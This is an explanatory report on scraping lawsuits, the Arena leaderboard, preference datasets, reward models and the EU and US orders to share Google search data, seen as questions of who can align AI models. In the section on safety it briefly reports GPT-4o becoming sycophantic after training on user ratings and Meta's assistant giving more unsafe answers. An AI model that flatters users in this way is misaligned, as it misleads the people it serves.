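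Reddit relies mainly on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with copy-protected films and music in mind. The section forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. In this case, the measure is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep bots out of its search results. SearchGuard tests visitors by sending their browsers a short program to run. An ordinary browser runs it without the user noticing, but software making searches on a huge scale usually fails. Reddit says SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by disguising its bots as people.

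Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on 31 July 2026 that most of the section 1201 case could continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains his reasons:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing an access lock | Continues against both companies | SearchGuard can count as a lock even though people can read the same pages |
| Supplying a tool to bypass an access lock | Continues against SerpApi | Nobody disputed that SerpApi designed or marketed the tool for this |
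| Supplying a tool to bypass a copying lock | Dismissed | SearchGuard does not control what people do with content once they have it |
| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Both are essentially about copying, so the Copyright Act overrides them |
| Civil conspiracy | Continues | An agreement to bypass a lock involves more than copying |

SerpApi argued that Reddit had no right to sue because it was "neither the owner nor the exclusive licensee" of the copyrights, as MLex's *Search engine crawler SerpApi moves to dismiss Reddit's DMCA claims* (2026) reports. Engelmayer disagreed, because "any person injured" can use section 1201. Reddit said SerpApi's tool had cost it licence fees by removing Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. Reddit also said it had written tens of thousands of the posts and comments itself.

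Perplexity argued that it had merely bought data someone else had scraped. It called Reddit's theory a "daisy chain", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer let the claim continue because Reddit alleges that Perplexity chose and ran the searches itself. A developer that buys a finished dataset from a scraper would have a better defence.

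Judges Engelmayer and Thompson disagreed about whether the Copyright Act overrides unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims. The facts of their cases differ. Reddit says Anthropic's bots visited Reddit and broke its user agreement, whereas SerpApi's bots visited Google. Thompson also had to resolve doubts in Reddit's favour.

### Google's own suit over SearchGuard

Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025 over the same lock, SearchGuard, and has lost twice. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first dismissed the case on 20 July 2026, eleven days before Engelmayer's ruling. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, quotes her two main reasons. Many search results contain nothing protected by copyright, so section 1201 does not apply to them. Where results included licensed material, such as photographs, Google had not shown that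 the copyright owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard to protect their work.

Google filed a new complaint in August that described its licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it on 9 November because it still lacked details about the licences, the copyright owners and the content, and gave Google until 30 November to file another. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

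Google has failed to enforce its own access controls in court, but Reddit, which did not build them, may still succeed. Engelmayer attributed the difference to the detail in Reddit's complaint, which described specific terms in its agreement with Google that restrict the use of Reddit's content and require protection against unauthorised access. If other judges accept this reasoning, a platform could strengthen its position against scrapers by writing similar terms into its data licences.

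### SerpApi's antitrust counterclaims

SerpApi responded on 28 August 2026 with two claims under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolisation. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 63-page filing. SerpApi objects to Reddit letting Google crawl its site while turning other search engines away. It says Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant could no longer index new Reddit posts from 1 July 2024. SerpApi wants triple damages and a court order against the practice.

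SerpApi argues that the timing is evidence of a commercial motive. Reddit had been blocking search engines other than Google for six months before Google introduced SearchGuard, the system Reddit now says protects copyright, in January 2025. Reddit's lawyer has conceded that Reddit has no DMCA claims for 2024.

The gap supports SerpApi's account of the motive, but a commercial motive is not illegal in itself, and American companies are generally free to choose their customers. SerpApi must show that Reddit or Google gained or kept a monopoly by unlawful means. It must also show that the arrangement harmed it, which may be harder for SerpApi than for a search engine like Bing. Reddit has denied that it shut the other search engines out because of Google's licence.

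If SerpApi wins, a court could order Reddit to treat crawlers more equally. That might give more companies access to public posts and scores, but probably not to the reaction log.

### Applying the claims to votes

These rulings concern access to text and search results. Thompson mentioned voting when she described Reddit's content, but no claim depended on it. Perplexity obtained the text from search results, which seldom show each reply's score. A court could rule differently in a case about votes alone.

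| Legal basis in the United States | Would it cover vote totals copied without text? |
|---|---|
| Copyright | No |
| Contract | Yes, if the scraper accepted terms that cover votes and copyright law does not override them |
| Trespass to servers | Yes, but only if the scraping harmed the servers |
| Unfair competition or unjust enrichment | Probably not |
| Section 1201 | Probably only if the same lock also protects copyrighted text |

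Copyright law can block an unfair competition claim over facts, even though it does not protect the facts themselves. In 1997, the National Basketball Association tried to stop Motorola from sending live scores to pagers. A federal appeals court in New York held that the scores were facts anyone could report, and that the Copyright Act overrode the league's state-law claim. The court left a narrow exception for very time-sensitive news, which would hardly apply to votes on a ten-year-old thread.

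Section 1201 could protect votes indirectly. A Reddit page shows scores beside users' replies, so a scraper that bypasses a lock on the page gains access to copyrighted text even if it keeps only the scores. Under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, the section would not cover a lock on a file of scores alone, but a developer making preference pairs needs the replies too. A robots.txt file probably would not count as a lock, because crawlers can ignore it.

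Reddit's reaction log has stronger legal protection than its public scores because Reddit does not publish the log. Anyone who took it without permission would probably have to break into Reddit's systems, which is a crime. Trade secret law also protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The lawsuits therefore matter mainly for public scores.

### Europe's database right

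European law has a right that suits vote totals better than copyright does. Under a 1996 directive, a company that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if the contents are not original. A developer that copied the scores of millions of replies could therefore infringe the right without copying any text. Repeatedly taking small amounts can also infringe it.

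The investment must go into collecting data that already exists. In 2004 the CJEU ruled that the organisers of British horse racing could not count the cost of drawing up their own lists of runners. A forum could argue that it only collects votes its users create, but a scraper could answer that those votes exist only because the forum provides the button. In 2021 the CJEU added that the copying must threaten the company's chance of recovering its investment. Reddit's licence income would help it show this.

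The EU database right belongs only to database makers based in the EU, so to claim it, an American company such as Reddit would have to show that a European subsidiary had made the investment and taken the financial risk. The United States has no equivalent right.

The EU also lets anyone with lawful access to a database carry out text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights, but they can't stop universities and other research organisations from mining for scientific research. A European university could therefore have a stronger legal position than a company that collected the same votes.

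### The dispute over the open web

Critics think these lawsuits would let platforms restrict access to pages that anyone can read. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that Reddit is using copyright law to control posts it does not own, on pages that belong to Google. Perplexity often links to the posts it uses, much as search engines do. The article warns that if such links can lead to liability, ordinary search engines and archives are at risk too. SerpApi (2026) also accuses Reddit of trying to profit from what people posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith".

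Reddit says it is defending the open internet and its users. It argues, among other things, that scrapers ignore deletions. Engelmayer took this seriously, noting that being able to delete posts helps people speak candidly about addiction, fertility and mental health. Google complains that it bears the cost of automated searches that bring it nothing.

The critics' warning is too broad because it includes search engines and archives that identify themselves and stay away when site owners ask. Engelmayer's ruling concerns companies that allegedly disguised their bots to get past a technical barrier. But sites can install bot checks cheaply, and his reasoning would apply to a researcher, archive or AI company that bypassed one.

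He also did not decide whether section 1201 applies only when the bypassing has some connection to copyright infringement. Federal appeals courts disagree on this. If no connection is required, a university team that bypasses a bot check to collect replies and their scores could break the law even if its use of the replies is fair use.

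## Whether control of reactions decides who can align models

Some people worry that control over votes, likes and ratings gives a few companies control over alignment. They argue that a developer needs human preference data to align a model well, and that a few companies hold most of this data. If so, only those companies can align models well, and their users' tastes become the standard for everyone.

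### Who holds reactions in late 2026

The largest collections belong to companies that also train AI models.

| Holder | Main sources of reactions |
|---|---|
| Google | YouTube likes and dislikes, ratings in Gemini, licences from Reddit and Stack Overflow |
| OpenAI | Ratings and side-by-side choices in ChatGPT, licences from Reddit and Stack Overflow |
| Meta | Likes on Facebook and Instagram, hearts and other reactions in Meta AI |
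| SpaceX | Likes on X, ratings in Grok, accepted and rejected code in Grok Build |
| Microsoft | Activity on LinkedIn, accepted and rejected code in GitHub Copilot |
| Anthropic | Ratings in Claude |
| Reddit | The full log of its users' votes |
| Annotation vendors | Workers who compare answers to order |
| Arena | Votes between pairs of chatbot answers |

Leading AI companies also train on their users' conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). Nobody has counted all the reactions, so the claim that a few companies hold "most" of them is a guess, but a reasonable one, because universities and small developers have nothing on this scale.

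But likes and forum votes don't seem essential. Anthropic is a leading developer even though it owns no social network and has no known licence for Reddit's data. It also has a popular assistant, however, so its example doesn't show that a developer could manage without reactions from its own users.

### How Arena collects and sells votes

Arena is a website where anyone can compare chatbots for free. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a question, two models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote. Arena then ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which it uses to give each model a single score rather than to score each answer.

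Arena's votes suit RLHF better than Reddit's do, because the same person sees both answers at once, without knowing how others voted, and the answers come from chatbots. In June 2026 Arena said it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

Arena publishes part of this data for researchers. Developers can get more by testing unreleased models on the site under code names. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena gives these developers conversation data to help them improve their models, after using software to remove personal information. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* gives Arena a perpetual licence to visitors' content and allows the companies behind the models to use that content to develop their products. The terms also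 forbid scraping, so developers can't simply collect the data from the site.

Since September 2025, Arena has sold a service called AI Evaluations. Customers receive an analysis of how people judged their model, along with what the company called "representative samples of feedback data". The price depends on how many comparisons, votes and prompts the customer uses, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies using Arena's evaluations by January 2026.

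Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that this income varies with use and is not guaranteed to recur. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

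At $100 million a year, Arena earns about $10 a year per monthly user. Reddit's licence income is at most about $1.50 a year per daily user. Using daily users for both would widen the gap, because Arena has fewer daily users than monthly ones. The comparison is rough because Arena's customers pay for analysis as well as data, but it suggests that developers value judgements of their own models far more than votes on forum posts.

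Competitors have tried to copy Arena's approach. Scale AI, an annotation vendor, started a similar ranking in September 2025 with unpaid voters in more than 100 countries. Scale told Bloomberg that people take part because they get free access to expensive models (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Another site, Yupp, attracted 1.3 million users and had some AI companies as paying customers, but it closed in March 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

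### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about unequal access to preference data. The researchers studied two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes with the companies they criticise, and they acknowledge that Cohere had submitted models to Arena.

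They estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in.

| Developer | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| Meta and Anthropic together | 23.2% |
| Leading academic and non-profit labs together | About 0.9% |
| Everyone else | About 36% |

Every comparison involves two models, so two developers can receive the same question. The shares therefore show which developers took part most often, and a large share for one developer does not stop another from seeing the same data.

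Arena widened the gap by showing some models far more often than others. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena also let developers test several unreleased versions at once, and Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues increased their test from one version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

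Hosting also affected how much data a developer received. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, Arena has to send it every question the model will answer. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. That 20% includes people's votes, but the questions sent to a developer's own server don't show which answer later won.

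#### The training experiment

To test whether the data was useful, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each version received the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

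| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, but knowledge did not improve. Almost three-quarters of the gain came from the first 30%, so a developer with a moderate amount of Arena data would get most of the benefit.

The experiment is weaker evidence about votes than it first appears, because the models learned from example answers rather than from a reward model trained on people's choices. Much of the gain may have come from practising on the kinds of question that Arena's visitors ask. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so training on earlier questions is good preparation for a later test. The study also didn't train a comparison model on ordinary chat logs, such as the public WildChat collection, and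 those logs might have helped nearly as much.

#### Arena's reply

Arena objected to the 112% figure because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation describes models in general and might be lower for models trained on Arena data. Arena is therefore right that the experiment doesn't show a doubling of success on Arena itself, though some advantage is likely.

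Arena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons and that the study had put the figure at 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers may not reveal the training data. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

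A third dispute is about developers testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score. Every score contains some random error, so the version they pick was probably lucky. Arena estimated that this luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address developers choosing their best score and hiding the rest.

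Arena has since started listing the models it retires, and it marks some scores as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the model's release. But developers may still test several versions in private and withdraw them. Although the rules are the same for everyone, a company that builds more models can collect more data.

In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed that Arena release all its data. That would remove most of the unfairness in access but give away some of what Arena now sells.

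### What paid comparisons cost

A developer without users can buy comparisons from a vendor, and Lambert prices a small contract at about $500,000. The vendor Mercor charges $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates, according to Sacra. Ordinary annotators cost less. If the whole $500,000 went to experts at Mercor's rates, it would buy roughly 2,500 to 8,300 hours of work, or 10,000 to 33,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each.

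In the WorldPM experiments, forum votes still helped noticeably with datasets of up to 100,000 comparisons, so a developer that can afford only a small contract has some reason to want access to the votes.

Buying and using this data also involves difficulties beyond its price. Lambert says developers often have to discard a large part of the first batches, and those who want comparisons of maths or code must reserve workers weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. A team buying this data for the first time may see no improvement in its model and still have to accept the remaining batches. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never influenced a finished model.

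Half a million dollars is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains large models. This suggests that a lack of money and experience excludes more developers than the platforms' control of votes does.

Vendors' standard terms also often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data, which keeps it from everyone else. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how its makers collected it. Researchers therefore can't fully examine the human judgements behind any of the models they can download.

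### Open datasets and AI labels

The strongest objection to the concentration argument is that developers have several substitutes for a large collection of reactions.

#### HelpSteer

The chipmaker NVIDIA pays annotators and publishes the results. Lambert names its HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains more than 40,000 human comparisons across several languages and subjects, and its licence allows commercial use. NVIDIA profits when more companies train models, which may be why it gives away data that other companies keep.

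A single dataset of this size can save a small developer the cost of its first contract. Replacing later contracts is harder because the dataset's annotators judged answers from other models, not from the one being trained.

#### AI feedback and written principles

AI feedback replaces human annotators with an existing AI model, but developers can create some preference pairs without any judge. In Lambert's example, the request is for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for one poem with that rule and another without it, then marks the first poem as preferred.

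In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which bases AI feedback on written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, then learns from the revisions. Next, an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle, and these choices train the reward model. In the original experiment, AI judged only harmfulness, and people still judged helpfulness.

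General-purpose models are fairly good at predicting what people like. On a test made from the choices of Arena's visitors, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 67.7% of the time. Eight leading open reward models, all trained specifically on preference data, scored between 59.2% and 64.2%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported these results in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, then used a mixture of human and AI labels to do better than either.

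#### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources rather than from a platform of their own. They then set out to find and correct the bad labels.

People labelled some of the initial set of about a million pairs under strict rules, and AI models labelled the rest. The people used search engines to check facts and AI tools to run code, but the rules did not allow them to leave the decision to an AI model. Before each decision, the models received similar pairs that people had already labelled.

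The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones, in order to find its weak points. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, the system looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs and sent them to the AI labellers. For pairs it got right, the number depended on its confidence:

number of new pairs = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer. At 70%, the system fetched three new pairs, and at 95% it fetched one. The team repeated the whole process eight times, so labelling effort went mainly to the kinds of question where the reward model was weak.

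The second stage covered tens of millions of other pairs and used no human labellers. The system accepted pairs for which the reward model's confidence was already high, which left fewer for AI models to check. The team kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Judge | Parameters | Predicting Arena visitors' choices | Average of seven tests |
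|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 65.3% | 70.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 70.6% | 79.3% |
| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model tested | 70 billion | 64.2% | 73.8% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model | 70 billion | 64.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 67.7% | 70.4% |

The smallest Skywork model did about as well overall as GPT-4o and NVIDIA's much larger reward model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the labels as well as their number, and they found in tests that the human labels were important.

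This is good evidence against the claim that only companies with large reaction logs can train a good reward model. But the team still needed human judgement, from its own annotators and from the people whose choices were in the public datasets. Some of those datasets may include Arena votes, which would make the test of Arena visitors' choices easier. If platforms restrict public data further, later teams will have fewer new human judgements to use.

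### What AI labels inherit

An AI judge's preferences come from its earlier training, which usually included human preference data. A developer that uses GPT-4o to label pairs of answers therefore indirectly uses the human judgements that OpenAI collected, along with the model's own biases. If the judge tends to pick long answers, a reward model trained on its choices will probably score long answers higher too.

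Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each choose correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If all three prefer longer answers, they will make the same errors, and a vote won't correct them. Liu and colleagues combined the decisions of several models to reduce bias from any one of them, but this cannot remove a bias they all share.

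Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on the RewardBench test either derived from the same base model or had very similar training data. A dozen developers may therefore appear to have decided separately what counts as a good answer when they have mostly copied one decision.

Written principles make some of these choices visible, because anyone can read a principle and object to it, which isn't practical with a million clicks. But a principle such as "choose the more respectful answer" doesn't define respect, so the AI judge applies a meaning learned from its training data.

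AI feedback also doesn't supply realistic questions. Lambert says that having people write prompts is now one of the main uses of human data apart from comparisons. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows what people ask and where its assistant fails, and may gain more from that knowledge than from users' ratings.

### Product appeal

Control of reactions most clearly affects how well a company can make a product people like. LMArena told visitors that developers use their votes to learn which phrasing sounds more helpful and "what tone feels more human".

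In 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena that an Arena statement, quoted by Willison (2025), described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also changed its rules and added the version of the model that the public could download.

Singh and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since training on Arena data made answers more appealing to the judge without adding knowledge. Meta's test of heart reactions and Cursor's training on accepted code also fit, since each company used reactions it had collected to get more of the same reactions.

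A competitor without a large product can still come fairly close. The Skywork models predict the general preferences of Arena's visitors better than a reward model trained on millions of forum votes. But they can't predict what a particular product's users want, such as when a programmer would rather see no suggestion. Knowledge of those preferences is hard to buy or imitate, and it helps established products keep their lead.

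### Safety

There is much less evidence that control of reactions decides who can make a safe model. Training on users' reactions has sometimes made models less safe. Meta's assistant gave unsafe answers slightly more often after training on heart reactions, OpenAI thinks thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a few hundred complaints about refusals badly damaged one of the WildReward models.

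Developers can use trained annotators, written rules and AI feedback to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A small company can do this without millions of users if it has the money and skill. It may have an advantage if it is under less pressure to please users.

Large companies have an advantage in finding rare failures. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a service with 10 million conversations a day will encounter it about ten times a day, while one with 10,000 will encounter it about once every 100 days. The large service still has to notice the fault, and user complaints can help. Testing companies may reduce this advantage. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

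### Whose values count

Who reacts matters most when a question has no correct answer. Suppose 60% of voters prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. A reward model trained on their votes will score blunt answers somewhat higher, and after RLHF the assistant may be blunt nearly all the time. If the site had attracted slightly different voters, the assistant might have become gentle instead for everyone who uses it.

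#### Evidence from preference datasets

*Value Imprint* (2024) was an early attempt to identify the values in preference data. Obi, Pant and colleagues listed seven groups of values from the philosophy and ethics literature. Five researchers then assigned one group to each of 6,501 texts from a dataset Anthropic had published.

| Group of values | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
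| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human rights and animal rights | 3.1% |

The team trained a model on these labels, used it to sort three complete datasets, and got similar results. In a check of 500 labels, people agreed with the model 84% of the time.

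Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets neglect social and democratic values. Their method doesn't really support this, because it measures what a conversation is about more than what the annotators preferred. Someone who asks how to bake bread wants information, whatever the values of the person judging the answers. The team also labelled both preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic's data, but it would have had to compare the two to learn which values the annotators rewarded. The results do show that questions about justice and rights were rare, so a reward model trained on this data would have had few examples of them to learn from.

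In the later study of Arena, Singh and colleagues say that the users who supply the judgements tend to be software developers. They cite a count of 33,000 published conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena has become more international, however, with the share of prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Language is still only a rough guide to people's values, since a Russian programmer may have more in common with an American programmer than with a Russian pensioner.

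Scale AI's ranking shows separate results by region, profession and age, so readers can at least see disagreements that a single ranking hides. Developers still need another basis for deciding whose preference to follow when the groups disagree.

#### The developer's own choices

Developers help set the standard alongside users, because they decide which reactions to count and how much weight to give them. At Meta, giving hearts different weights produced different assistants from the same users' reactions. Developers also write detailed instructions for paid annotators, who may then reward an answer they would not have chosen for themselves.

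A company with a large record of user reactions has more ways to learn what its users value, but it can ignore what it learns. Other companies can still choose their own principles, hire annotators from many countries, or adopt the preferences of an existing AI model. Each approach gives some people a say in how the assistant behaves, but the public can rarely tell who they are.

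## Legal and technical ways to share reaction data

Regulators, researchers and users have tried several ways to get reaction data out of the companies that hold it. Courts and regulators can order a company to share it, users can request copies of their own data, and volunteers can build collections that anyone may use. These methods give more developers access to reactions, but they can also pass records of people's behavior to companies those people have never heard of.

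### Google's search data

The two largest orders to share reactions concern Google Search. A click on a search result is an implicit reaction, because the searcher picked that result over the others. If the searcher comes back to the results a few seconds later, the page they clicked on probably wasn't much use.

#### The American ruling

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. He reasoned in part that more users produce more clicks, that the clicks help Google improve its results, and that better results attract more users. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals together. In a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% had appeared only on Google and less than 5% only on Microsoft's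 Bing.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share part of its index of web pages and some data on users' behaviour with "qualified competitors". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* says the behavioural data includes which links people click and how long they hover over them. The court called it the "raw material" Google uses to improve its search engine. Mehta thought sharing it was necessary to deny Google the benefits of breaking the law, according to Courthouse News.

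The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, fears that Mehta cut down the government's proposals so much that the shared data may be of little use.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google wins, it will probably no longer have to share the data. They asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

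#### The European order

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, has required Google since March 2024 to share ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines. Google set up a licensing programme, but PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that it attracted only one licensee, which took a small sample. The data was four and a half months old on average, and Google's privacy filter had removed nearly all unusual searches. A full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

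Google also argued that AI chatbots do not qualify because they are not search engines. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission decided that a chatbot qualifies if it can search the web, even if search is only part of the service. The Commission thinks Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT or Claude at finding web content because of the data Google has gathered from its search engine.

| | United States | European Union |
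|---|---|---|
| Who can get the data | "Qualified competitors" | Search engines and chatbots with web search that have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU |
| Reactions included | Clicks and hovering, among others | Clicks, viewing time, hovering, scrolling and returns to the results page |
| Advertising | Google's advertising data excluded | Clicks on ads included, but not the advertisers' web addresses |
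| Price | Google's marginal cost | The cost of sharing plus a limited return, with a possible extra margin for very large companies |
| Status | Under appeal | Sharing due to start in January 2027, but Google has gone to court |

European applicants must also have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. An independent auditor must then check their safeguards before they receive any data. These conditions exclude universities and most small developers.

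Recipients will learn where each result appeared on the page and how the searcher responded to it. The order covers results in Google's "Forums" tab, so a recipient could see which Reddit threads people opened and how long they stayed, without any agreement with Reddit.

However, recipients may use the data only to improve search. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* rules out training general-purpose AI models on it. A chatbot company could use the clicks to train the part of its system that chooses which web pages to read, but probably not to train a reward model that teaches the chatbot what tone or level of detail people like. The largest compulsory transfer of reactions so far will therefore do little directly for alignment.

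The EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, had raised the question of AI training before the final decision. Its chair, Talus (2026), wrote to the Commission that including chatbots would probably affect how companies reused the data and how someone might re-identify the searchers. The board also warned that the same privacy measures might not be enough in other cases, so a platform could not simply copy them to release its vote logs.

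Google challenged the order in the EU's court in Luxembourg on 29 September and asked the judges to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

#### What the privacy filters remove

Google's filter keeps a search only if at least 30 signed-in users have typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removes 90–100% of distinct searches. The Commission's filter splits each search into words, names, addresses and similar parts, and checks whether more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part. This removes only 10–20% of distinct searches.

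The Commission's decision gives the example of the search "bus from dundrum to red cow". If only one person has ever typed it, Google's filter removes it, but the Commission's filter would probably keep it because many people have used each of the words. Both filters would usually remove a search for a private person's name and home address.

The Commission also requires Google to remove account details and exact times, and to release a search only if at least 1,000 users share the same language, area and type of device that day. Google may link at most three searches by the same person. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records and may not try to identify anyone.

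Google objects that ordinary words can identify someone when combined. For example, a search that mentions a village, a rare job and an illness may point to one person. Google says its security team linked searches to named users in less than two hours. The Commission replies that Google used 10 to 15 engineers, chose the worst cases, and ignored the safeguards that recipients must have.

The Commission's evidence also has gaps. In one test, its experts used a language model to sort searches into 30,000 groups that might each come from one person, then checked the five most sensitive groups by hand. None directly identified anyone, but five is a small sample. In another test, the experts could link very similar searches about 50% of the time in groups of 5,000; their report had mistakenly given the figure as 20%. But linking two nearly identical searches reveals little, and the success rate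 for unrelated searches was close to chance.

Google has a commercial interest in a strict filter, because a filter that protects its users also makes the data less useful to its competitors. The Commission found that Google had paid several participants in the public consultation. That is good reason to be suspicious of the campaign, but the point about combinations of words still needs an answer.

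### Copies requested by users

Users can get some reaction data out of a platform by requesting their own. Under the GDPR, people can ask for the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. European regulators interpret this to include records of what a person did on a service, but not what the company inferred from those records. The right applies only if the company's legal basis for processing the data is consent or a contract, so a company that relies on legitimate interest does not have to provide the data in this way.

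The DMA gives a stronger right to users of the largest services, including YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. They can authorise another company to receive their data continuously and free of charge. With permission from enough users, a developer could assemble a log of likes without the platform's agreement. The rule does not cover Reddit or X, although the GDPR still applies to them.

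Reddit's data export includes the user's own votes, which outsiders otherwise can't see. It lists links to posts and the direction of each vote, but not the text of the posts. To make preference pairs, a developer would still need the text of the replies, which belongs to other people and which Reddit now tries to release only under licence.

Donated votes would also come from an unusual group, since people who request an archive and upload it somewhere else probably care more about technology than most users do. A few very active donors could supply most of the votes, so a developer would have to limit how much each donor's votes counted.

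### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Eligible researchers can apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and like counts, but they need a national regulator's approval for internal data, under rules that took effect in October 2025. Those rules mention individual users' engagement histories as an example of what researchers may request, so an approved team could in principle see part of a reaction log.

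Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They may use the data only to study risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health, and ways to reduce them. A team could probably train a reward model on likes to test whether the model favours false health claims, but it could not pass the likes to a developer to improve a chatbot.

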